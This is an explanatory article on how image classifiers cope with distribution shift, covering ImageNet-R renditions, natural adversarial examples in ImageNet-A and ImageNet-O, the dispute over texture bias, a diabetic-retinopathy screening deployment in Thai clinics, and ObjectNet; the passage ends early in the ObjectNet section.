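# Distribution shift robustness in image classifiers: renditions, natural adversarial examples, and changes of year, place and camera

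## Image classifiers, ImageNet and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "strawberry", "lighthouse" or "Norwich terrier". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. Developers usually test a trained network on pictures they held back from training, which normally come from the same collection as the training set. A high score is therefore evidence only that the network can label other pictures of that kind correctly. People also use classifiers on pictures from other cameras, years and countries, and sometimes on drawings. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data in a test or in use a *distribution shift*, and they call a classifier robust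 to a shift if its accuracy drops little under that shift.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer transforms the output of the layer before it, and the last layer produces one number per class, the class score or *logit*. Logits can take any value. The *softmax* function turns $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

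$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a three-class classifier assigns a picture the logits 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and 1 for fox. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the softmax values are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The predicted label is "dog", and the *confidence* is 0.867.

Softmax values add up to one for any input, so a classifier whose only classes are dog, wolf and fox would also divide a photograph of a teapot among those three, possibly with a high value for one of them. A confidence of 0.867 corresponds to an 86.7% chance of being right only where someone has checked confidence against accuracy on similar data, and agreement on one dataset may not carry over to the next.

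During training, an algorithm computes a loss for each labelled picture, usually $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The network can learn any cue that lowers the loss. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, green pixels help predict "cow", and the finished network may depend on them. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the label correct is called a *shortcut*. Held-out pictures from the same collection will not expose this shortcut, because most cows in them stand on grass too, but a picture of a cow on a beach might.

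The standard score is *top-1 accuracy*, the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. The error rate is the remaining share. Top-1 accuracy ignores the classifier's confidence and counts all mistakes equally, so confusing two breeds of terrier lowers the score as much as labeling a terrier "radiator".

### ImageNet-1K

Most research on robust image classification uses ImageNet-1K, a dataset from a 2012 competition. It has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, with 50,000 further images on which researchers report their scores. It is a subset of ImageNet-21K, which has roughly 21,000 classes and 14 million labelled images. Many groups have released models trained on ImageNet-1K, so researchers can compare hundreds of them without training any. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 of them under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural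 Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

The ImageNet project told its annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Some renditions were included anyway, and the "triceratops" class has many because the animal is extinct, but a network trained on ImageNet-1K is still trained almost entirely on photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) deliberately reversed the instruction to build ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions.

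The ImageNet classes also vary in difficulty. They include both Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which many people cannot tell apart. A ResNet-50, a widely used mid-sized network, reaches about 76% top-1 accuracy over all 1,000 classes, according to Taori and colleagues. On a subset of 200 classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose partly so that any mistake would be glaring, a ResNet-50 reaches 92.1%. Many of the newer test sets cover only some of the ImageNet classes, so comparing a score on one of them with the full ImageNet score mixes the effect of the shift with the effect of an easier class list. Restricting the ImageNet test images to the classes in the new test set avoids this problem.

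### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Data are *in-distribution* (ID) if they come from the same source as a model's training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from a different one. A robustness test compares a model's accuracy on a standard test set with its accuracy on a shifted one. The gap is informative only if it is possible to classify the shifted set as accurately as the standard set. Taori and colleagues therefore restricted their natural test sets to ones whose labels people had checked thoroughly, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap.

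They also distinguished natural from synthetic shifts, a distinction that organises most of the later literature. A *natural shift* consists of unmodified images, while a *synthetic shift* consists of existing images altered by computer to test robustness, for example by adding noise, simulated fog or heavy JPEG compression. Blur is synthetic when a program adds it to a sharp photograph and natural when the photograph was blurry to begin with. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry pictures by searching the photo site Flickr.

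Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and to control precisely, since a tester can apply the same fog at five strengths to any image. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether results on synthetic shifts predict anything about natural ones. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that some training methods built on computer-altered images improved accuracy on renditions and on real blur, though the methods they tried did little for photographs from a new country. Both groups would accept that classifiers which score well on artificial fog still need to be tested on real pictures.

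All of these tests keep the list of classes fixed. A shift in the inputs changes $P(x)$, how often each kind of image $x$ appears, but not the correct label for any image. A cartoon lighthouse is still a lighthouse, so the classifier can get it right. An image from an *unknown class*, one missing from the list, has no correct answer available. If a zoo's camera photographs an okapi and the list has no okapi, the best a system can do is flag the image as unfamiliar, for instance because its confidence is low. Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for both situations. A survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, distinguishes OOD *generalization* (giving the right answer on shifted inputs) from OOD *detection* (noticing that an input does not belong). A classifier can be good at one and poor at the other. The failures discussed from here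 on are failures of generalization.

### The model families, and three ways to train and use them

Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, so the same edge or texture detector operates at every position. ResNet is a convolutional design with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make very deep networks trainable. The number in ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 is the number of layers. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that splits each block into parallel paths.

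Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and use *self-attention*, which makes each patch's representation a weighted mixture of the representations of all patches. This lets distant parts of the image interact from the first layer.

Image-text models train on images paired with captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two networks on 400 million pairs from the web to produce similar outputs for an image and its own caption, and different outputs for an image and a caption from another pair.

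Any of these networks can go through *pretraining*, a first round of training on a large general dataset, followed by *fine-tuning*, a further round on data for a specific task. One ResNeXt that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had trained on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, before its developers fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K, which is around one-thousandth the size.

CLIP can also do *zero-shot classification*, which needs no labelled examples of the task. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a lighthouse". The program runs the phrases through the text network and the image through the image network, then picks the phrase whose output is closest to the image's. The user can change the classes by editing the phrases.

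Whether a test set is OOD depends on the model's training data, so pretraining on web data makes it harder to separate ID from OOD. Drawings are OOD for a network trained only on ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that Instagram has plenty of renditions, so they did not count the Instagram model's gains on drawings as evidence that pretraining in general helps. The problem has grown now that the usual starting point in AI is a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted. Many of these models take images and answer in free text. Yang and colleagues still treat distribution shift as one of nine open areas in making such models reliable and responsible.

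### A classifier in eleven Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and it can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand's health ministry set a goal of screening 60% of people with diabetes every year. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the country had about 4.5 million such patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed the back of each patient's eye and sent the picture to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed this process for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the answers took another week or two. Most nurses felt able to spot disease but not to grade it; one told the researchers, "I know if it's not normal,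 but I don't know what to call it."

Google's classifier detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in laboratory tests and could in principle return a result within ten minutes. Over eight months, Beede's team visited 11 clinics where nurses were using it, in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai.

The developers had trained the network on high-quality scans and, as a safeguard, designed the system so that it would not grade images below a set standard of quality. In the clinics, nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. The rules required those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no disease in their scans. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures to meet the threshold. Slow internet connections also caused delays, but that was a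 problem with the set-up, not a distribution shift. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede reported that eye specialists later began reviewing the ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and referral was no longer automatic.

Hendrycks and colleagues fairly cite this episode as a case of laboratory-tuned classifiers degrading in the field, but the documented degradation was mostly that the system gave fewer answers. Evidence on the accuracy of the answers is better than the episode suggests. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at nine primary care sites in the Thai national programme, with 7,651 patients analysed. In detecting sight-threatening cases, the system had an accuracy of 94.7%, against 93.5% for the retina specialists who read the same images. Its sensitivity,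 the share of diseased patients it caught, was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the specialists.

| Measure, sight-threatening disease | Deep-learning system | Retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity (share of patients without it correctly cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |

*AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review in the trade journal Retinal Physician, reports that 8% to 39% of images were still rejected in the Thai multisite study. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial in The Lancet Digital Health, Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted the accuracy result but pointed out that the problems with cameras, operators and connections still had no validated solution.

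Accuracy on the images that a system grades can therefore stay high while the system becomes much less useful, and rejecting the worst photographs may even raise it. Anyone testing a classifier with a reject option has to report the rejection rate alongside the accuracy. One round of testing may not be enough. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* warns that patients and surroundings can change after launch, and recommends continued monitoring.

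### Shifts without an attacker

Nobody in the clinics was trying to fool the system. A large and separate literature studies what happens when somebody is. The attacker takes an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ to its pixels that makes the network $f$ fail:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel value. The usual method, projected gradient descent, calculates how to change each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats. Taori and colleagues tested caps as low as 0.5/255 and 2/255. A cap of 2/255 allows a change of up to two brightness levels out of 256, which a person would be unlikely to notice.

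Taori and colleagues class the result as a synthetic shift. It is a worst case calculated against a network, and it is mainly a security concern. A dim clinic or a foreign shopfront is an ordinary condition that would occur regardless of the network. The terminology makes this difference less clear, because researchers also use the term *natural adversarial examples* for unaltered photographs selected because a particular classifier gets them wrong, such as those in the test set ImageNet-A.

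### The order of work

To test a classifier for such failures, researchers first choose shifted test sets. They usually start with renditions and hard natural photographs, which both reuse ImageNet's classes, so an existing model needs no retraining. Next they test changes of year and camera, then changes of country and household income. These later tests need pictures with reliable records of where, when and how they were taken.

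Testers need to decide how to score robustness before they compare remedies. More accurate models also tend to do better on shifted data, so a tester who ignores this will credit a remedy with a gain that any better model would have shown. The standard correction is *effective robustness*, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's in-distribution (ID) score predicts. It also helps to know whether different models fail on the same images, because if they do, a second model is a poor backup for the first. Comparing a new training method or architecture with more varied data makes sense only after these two steps. The last technical step is to adapt a pretrained model to the task and repeat the shifted tests, because fine-tuning can undo the robustness gained from pretraining.

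## Testing on drawings, toys and other renditions

A rendition depicts an object in a form other than an ordinary photograph, such as a painting, a tattoo or a plush toy. Training on ImageNet-1K exposes a network to few renditions, but people can recognise them without special practice. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju, who found that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. If a classifier does much worse on renditions than on photographs, the classifier is probably at fault rather than the pictures.

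### Building ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks's team searched mainly on Flickr, combining the name of a class with a word for a style, such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture" or "video game". A search for "lighthouse cartoon" also returns pictures of other things, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, picked out the images that showed a cartoon lighthouse. Graduate students then checked the selected images and removed any with a wrong label or more than one correct label.

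The team had several reasons for using only 200 classes. Renditions of some objects are scarce. Radiators, for example, were harder to find than strawberries. Triceratops, which already has many renditions in ImageNet, is not on the final list. Using all 1,000 classes would also have forced annotators to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier, which would have produced many wrong labels.

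Some of the line drawings come from an older test set, ImageNet-Sketch. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* because the largest sketch collection they knew of covered only 345 classes, which differed from ImageNet's. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, limited the results to black-and-white images, and started with 100 per class. They then deleted irrelevant images by hand and, where fewer than 50 remained, added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50. The finished set has 50 images per class, the same as the standard ImageNet test set.

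When Hendrycks's team reused these drawings, they removed mirrored duplicates, all-black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang's team had collected incorrectly.

ImageNet-Sketch is very hard for older networks. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled 12.04% of the sketches correctly. It called a stethoscope a hook, a tricycle a safety pin and an Afghan hound a mop. Wang and colleagues conjectured that AlexNet had responded to one part of each drawing, such as the curve of the stethoscope's tube or the hound's shaggy fur.

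### The drop in accuracy, and the class list behind it

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K on three sets of images:

| Test images | Classes covered | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | all 1,000 | 23.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | the 200 in ImageNet-R | 7.9% |
| ImageNet-R renditions | the same 200 | 63.9% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they share a class list, and error rises by 56 percentage points between them. Comparing 63.9% with the familiar 23.9% would give a rise of 40 points, which understates the effect of the shift by 16 points.

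Testers also have to decide which answers the model may give. They can take the highest of a standard ImageNet classifier's 1,000 logits, or ignore 800 of them and take the highest of the 200 that belong to the test set's classes. With $S$ as the set of 200 classes and $z_k$ as the logit of class $k$, the two rules are:

$$\hat{y}_{1000} = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,\dots,1000\}} z_k \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_{200} = \arg\max_{k \in S} z_k$$

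Suppose a cartoon lighthouse gets a logit of 7.2 for "comic book", 6.0 for "lighthouse" and 5.1 for "castle". "Comic book" is an ImageNet class but is not among the 200. Taking the highest logit across all 1,000 classes gives "comic book", which counts as an error, while taking the highest among the 200 gives "lighthouse", which is correct. Restricting the choice to the 200 can never lower accuracy, because a correct class that beats 999 rivals also beats 199 of them. The size of any increase depends on the model and the images. Classes such as "comic book" probably attract more drawings than photographs, so using different rules for the two sets would distort the accuracy gap between them.

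Hendrycks and colleagues do not state in their paper which rule they used, though they released their code. A new model's score is comparable with the 63.9% only if both were calculated under the same rule. Users of a zero-shot model such as CLIP face the same choice when they decide whether to write 200 class phrases or 1,000.

The overall score has little sampling error. If the images were independent draws, an error rate of 63.9% on 30,000 images would have a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point. For a single class with 150 images, the margin is about eight points, so small differences between classes could be due to chance.

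### The texture-bias explanation

The best-known explanation for such failures is that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur or scales, which renditions change or remove. The main evidence comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They defined a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles is a texture but a single bottle is not. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form.

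Geirhos and colleagues began by turning 160 photographs of objects into black silhouettes and edge drawings. Networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the difference was larger on the edge drawings. The researchers did not treat this as proof of texture bias, because the networks had trained on photographs and might do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture, whichever cue it lacked. The same problem affects any conclusion drawn from ImageNet-R.

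To get around it, they made *cue-conflict* images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another. Each combines a photograph of an object, such as a cat, with a photograph of a texture, such as elephant skin. A style-transfer algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until a neural network's internal features for it match the layout of the cat and the texture statistics of the skin. The team used 16 everyday categories and made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280. They used only source photographs that all four networks in the test had classified correctly.

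Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks classified the same images, and the team mapped their 1,000 classes onto the 16 categories. After leaving out the images whose shape and texture came from the same category, the team calculated:

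$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts towards shape, "elephant" counts towards texture, and "dog" counts towards neither. The formula excludes answers that match neither. A network that gave the shape category for 150 of the 1,200 conflict images, the texture category for 450 and some other category for 600 would therefore have a shape bias of 25%, although it named the shape only 12.5% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

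The difference was still large. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for the ResNet-50. The other three networks, all convolutional, ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. When the team told another group of people to ignore shape and report the texture, that group still leaned substantially towards shape.

The bias depended on the training data, not just the ResNet design. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that redraws each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. The team also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without knowing how they fitted together. When it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers for 70.0% of images, compared with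 10.0% when it was trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. Ordinary ImageNet therefore gives a network much less reason to learn shapes, and a network that relies on texture may be taking a shortcut.

### The case against texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute both the cue-conflict images and the conclusion. They argue that style transfer carries over more than texture. An image with the "texture" of chairs also contains colours and pieces of chair outline, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to those. The algorithm also covers the background with the texture, which gives a network that pools evidence across the whole image far more signal for the texture class than for the shape class. They suspect that the human results were also biased, because the icons people clicked on showed object outlines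 and may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

In one of the original control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with a texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, which supports the point about backgrounds. The researchers cautioned that the images separate shape from texture less clearly, so the result is hard to interpret.

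Burgert and colleagues also object that a conflict between cues shows which cue a classifier favours, and this may differ from how much it depends on each cue in an ordinary photograph. They therefore suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 images for each of 16 categories, mostly images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail while preserving strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the images to greyscale. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, the shape of the object's parts, they used a 6 × 6 grid. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names.

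The table gives the accuracy on altered images as a share of the accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

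The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the 6 × 6 shuffle broke up the object's parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The pattern was the same across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after texture suppression and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. It relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebra, corn and stone wall.

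However, these figures do not compare equal treatments. The team measured how much of each feature survived, on scales where an unaltered image scores 1. The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape. The two scales measure different things, but the filter looks milder, and a milder treatment should reduce accuracy less whatever the network relies on. The network also lost 38% of its accuracy across the full class list after a filter that left about half the texture, which suggests that texture matters a good deal. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them and that shuffling adds artificial block edges. They add that some modern training recipes alter images in similar ways, which may help models trained with them on this test.

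Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, such as the individual bottles in a picture full of them. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of a bottle's neck as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a ResNet-50 that relies more than people do on detail within small regions of the image. The newer experiment gives good reason to doubt that this detail is mostly surface pattern, but it does not rule out texture as an important cue.

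Burgert and colleagues review two earlier findings that may matter more for making a classifier robust than what the cue is called. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) found that training on stylised images may improve robustness independently of any increase in shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises. A higher shape bias is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even if the texture account is right about why ordinary networks fail.

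### What ImageNet-R can decide

Hendrycks and colleagues took their results as support for the idea that networks are biased towards texture. Networks did badly on pictures with unfamiliar textures, and training on images with distorted textures recovered some of the lost accuracy. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021), a member of the team, describes ImageNet-R as emphasising shape over texture.

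But renditions usually change more than texture. An embroidered lion may keep the outline of a real one and lose only the fur. A cartoon lion may have enormous eyes, flat colours and no background, and an origami lion has different contours. A network that relied on texture would fail on many of these pictures, and so would one that relied on the shapes of small parts. Failure on ImageNet-R does not show which of the two a network relied on, because the images do not change one feature while holding the others fixed.

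Changing how networks are trained improves their accuracy on renditions a little. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), an AlexNet with ordinary training scored 10.28% on ImageNet-Sketch, one trained with Stylized-ImageNet scored 17.62%, and one trained on images passed through random filters scored 18.09%. Both treatments disturb texture, so dependence on texture probably explains some of the failures. But they also expose the network to a wider range of images, which could help for other reasons, and the networks still misclassified more than 80% of the sketches. On ImageNet-R, adding stylised training images lowered the ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 58.5%. Wang and colleagues took a more direct approach, penalising AlexNet's early layers whenever a small patch of the image was enough to predict the class. This raised accuracy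 on ImageNet-Sketch from 12.04% to 13.06%.

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) recorded which connections inside a network carried strong signals for each class and calculated how much these patterns differed between classes. For a trained ResNet-50, the average difference was 0.227 on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.078 on ImageNet-R. An older convolutional design and a vision transformer showed similar falls. The classes are evidently less distinct inside these networks for renditions, but the measurement does not identify the missing feature either. Some of the fall may also come from comparing all of ImageNet's classes with the 200 in ImageNet-R.

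ImageNet-R is better for testing whether a classifier trained on photographs still gives the right label when the object is drawn, sewn or carved. To find out why the classifier fails, a tester needs controlled images like those of Geirhos or Burgert.

### Limits of the score

The published ImageNet-R error rate averages over about fifteen styles, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not break it down. Two classifiers could both score 60% while one fails mostly on line drawings and the other mostly on sculptures. A museum that wants to label engravings should test classifiers on engravings separately. ImageNet-Sketch is closer to that use, since it has one broad style and all 1,000 classes, but some classes include flipped and rotated copies and so have fewer than 50 distinct drawings.

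The choice of classes also limits what the score measures. More than half of the 200 classes are animals, because the team favoured objects that people often draw or make into toys. A good score is therefore weak evidence of performance on most of the other 800 classes, such as radiators. The average can also hide poor performance on a small group of classes, such as the vehicles or the musical instruments.

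Label quality is harder to judge. Two rounds of human checking should have removed most of the obvious mistakes, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate what share of the labels are still wrong or how accurately people classify the finished set. The "pirate ship" class in ImageNet-Sketch shows that manual cleaning can miss an entire class. Some correct labels may be impossible to recover from the picture. The class list includes 31 dog breeds, among them the toy poodle and the standard poodle, which differ mainly in size. A cartoon of a poodle on a blank background doesn't show how big the dog is.

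Wrong or undecidable labels cannot plausibly account for a gap of 56 points, but they matter more for stronger models. The ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram images had a 24.2% error rate on ImageNet-R. If five points of that came from such labels, they would make up about a fifth of its apparent mistakes, and a ranking of models that differ by a point or two would be unreliable without rechecking the labels.

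## Collecting natural images that classifiers get wrong

A tester who uses renditions knows in advance roughly what is unusual about them. Classifiers also fail on ordinary photographs, but these failures are harder to collect, because a good classifier labels most photographs correctly and nobody can list in advance the ones it will get wrong. *Adversarial filtration* finds them by running a fixed model over a large pool of photographs and discarding every one that the model labels correctly. The photographs that remain are called natural adversarial examples. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build ImageNet-A, which contains hard photographs of ImageNet classes, and its companion ImageNet-O, which contains objects from outside those classes.

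### Building ImageNet-A

The team chose 200 ImageNet classes different enough that confusing any two would be an egregious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They left out rare classes such as "snow leopard", products that had changed since 2012 such as "iPod", vague classes such as "spiral" and common backdrops such as "valley". They also avoided classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house", because a photograph of all three has more than one correct label.

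The team needed a large pool of images to filter, because starting with ImageNet's own test images would have left some classes empty after the first filter. They found pictures online through the labels and tags people had added, using sources that included Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, where users post and identify wildlife.

The team filtered the images with two ResNet-50 networks. They had trained one on ImageNet-1K and then fine-tuned it on the 200 classes. The other was a standard ImageNet-1K network restricted to the 200 relevant logits. Each network classified ten crops of every image, and the team dropped the image if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. For example, if a network gave a dragonfly picture 60% for "grasshopper" and 20% for "dragonfly", the team would drop the picture even though the network's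 answer was wrong, because they wanted clear mistakes rather than near misses.

The networks made some mistakes far more often than others, such as mixing up Persian cats and lynxes. To keep a few such pairs from dominating the test set, the team allowed each confusion at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then hand-picked clear images that showed only one of the classes. This took several months. Basart, who worked on the dataset, notes that a single class could require looking at more than 1,000 images.

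The team gives the numbers for dragonflies:

| Step | Dragonfly images left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | – |
| Apply the two ResNet-50 filters | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Allow each confusion at most 15 times | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Select by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one downloaded picture in a thousand reached the test set. Time limited the last step more than quality did, since the team could have selected hundreds more. Given the cap, the 1,452 shortlisted dragonfly pictures must have received at least 97 different wrong labels.

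Selecting by hand matters more here than in an ordinary dataset, because adversarial filtration concentrates labelling errors. If a user has tagged a damselfly as a dragonfly, a network that predicts "damselfly" appears to be wrong, and the image is kept. If 1% of the 81,413 downloaded images had wrong labels and all of those passed the filters, they would make up about 9% of the 8,925 remaining images. Anyone who builds a test set this way needs to plan to check the remaining images, not just a sample of the original pool.

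### Reading a score on ImageNet-A

The finished set has 7,500 images, an average of 37.5 per class. The two filter networks fail on it by construction, so the team trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, which scored 2.17% accuracy. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%, while ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The new network's low score suggests that the failures are not specific to the two filters' weights. Networks with other architectures also do badly on these images.

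ResNet-50's 98% error rate on ImageNet-A doesn't apply to difficult photographs in general, let alone to all photographs from iNaturalist. Hendrycks's team kept only the hardest images. Their filters discarded 89% of the dragonfly pictures because at least one network got at least one crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. ImageNet-A can expose failures that an average over ordinary pictures would hide, but its error rates don't predict those of a wildlife survey.

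The team estimates that its graduate students would label about 90% of the images correctly. It doesn't describe a formal experiment to support this figure, and the students had memorised the class list, so other people might do worse. Even if the true figure were much lower, people would still do far better than the ResNet-50. But if careful people mislabel one image in ten, small differences between classifiers that score around 90% may reflect the labels more than robustness.

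### Confident answers about unknown classes

ImageNet-O applies the same filtering to OOD detection, the task of recognizing when an image belongs to an unknown class. The team took the much larger ImageNet collection, removed the ImageNet-1K classes, and kept images that a ResNet-50 still assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 clear pictures by hand. For example, a Tyrannosaurus rex looks like a triceratops, which is an ImageNet-1K class, but a classifier should still treat it as unknown.

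A detector needs an *anomaly score*, which should be higher for unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues used the negative of the classifier's confidence:

$$s(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

The system flags every image whose score is above a threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and *recall* is the share of all unknown images that the system flags. If it flags 600 images and 150 are unknown, precision is 25%. Since there are 2,000 unknown images in total, recall is 7.5%. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises performance over all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

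The chance level depends on the mix of images. The test combines the 2,000 unknown images with the standard ImageNet test images for 200 known classes, which come to 10,000 at 50 per class. If a system flags images at random, the expected precision is the same at every threshold:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 16.7\%$$

A ResNet-50 had an AUPR of 16.2%, slightly below chance. The team had chosen the unknown images for their high ResNet-50 confidence, which helps explain the low score. The largest vision transformer they tested reached only 24.8%. They recommend using ImageNet-O only for models whose training data are limited to ImageNet-1K, because the test becomes trivial for a model that has trained on the unknown classes. This probably rules out models pretrained on broad web data.

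### Failure modes, as observed

While building ImageNet-A, Hendrycks's team looked at tens of thousands of photographs that had passed the filters, and noticed several recurring kinds of mistake.

Some networks applied a class too broadly. They labelled bicycles and even circles as tricycles, and keyboards and calculators as digital clocks. Thin lines radiating from a point could be labelled "harvestman", a long-legged relative of the spider. Other mistakes, including some on dragonflies, seemed to come from relying too heavily on colour and texture. In one demonstration, a network labelled an image "banana" with high confidence, but changing the colours corrected the label.

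The networks also seemed to use backgrounds and accompanying objects in place of the object itself. They associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. These are plausible shortcuts, since photographs of hummingbird feeders, for example, often include hummingbirds.

Predictions could also change erratically between video frames. As an American alligator swam, the predicted classes included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". A system that processes video could look for such errors by checking whether nearby frames agree, but agreement would not prove that the answer was right.

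These observations did not come from controlled tests. The team didn't photograph the same shovel with and without snow, and they had already removed the correctly classified images from the pool, so they could not tell how often a network is shown snow without predicting "shovel". They illustrated some failures with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction, but finding out what the network would have predicted without a highlighted background requires changing the background.

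### Controlled photographs in ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, controlled the conditions of each photograph in advance. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk to photograph household objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. A participant might be asked to photograph a chair lying on its side in the washroom.

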